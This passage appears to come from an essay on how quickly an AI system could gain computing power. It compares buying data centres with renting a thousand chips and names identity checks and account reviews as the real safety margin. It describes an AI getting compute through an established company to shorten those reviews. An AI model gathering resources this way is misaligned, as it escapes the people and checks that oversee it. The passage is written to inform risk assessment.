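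Buying a finished asset avoids the wait only because someone else started building it years earlier. The purchase can quickly give one buyer more computing power, but it does not increase the world's total. A plan that needed more chips or electricity than already existed would still have to wait for factories, power plants and grid connections.

Large purchases also involve long chains of sequential steps. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing equipment. A buyer has to raise that money and persuade lenders and suppliers to do business with it. A large data centre is also hard to hide, since its cooling equipment is visible from space.

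The objection is much stronger for small amounts. A system that needed only a thousand chips could rent them, so a shortage of electrical transformers would not delay it. If an established company rented them on its behalf, the company would have a credit record and a history with its suppliers, so the account reviews might also be short. But the system would then depend on people, who work at human speed and can ask questions, refuse or report what they see.

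An assessor can't count the years needed to build a data centre as a safety margin against a system that needs only rented computers. For such a system, the margin is the days or months that identity checks and account reviews take. The people who run those checks can lengthen it. For example, cloud providers could require a longer payment history before they rent out a thousand chips at once, though honest new customers would also have to wait longer.
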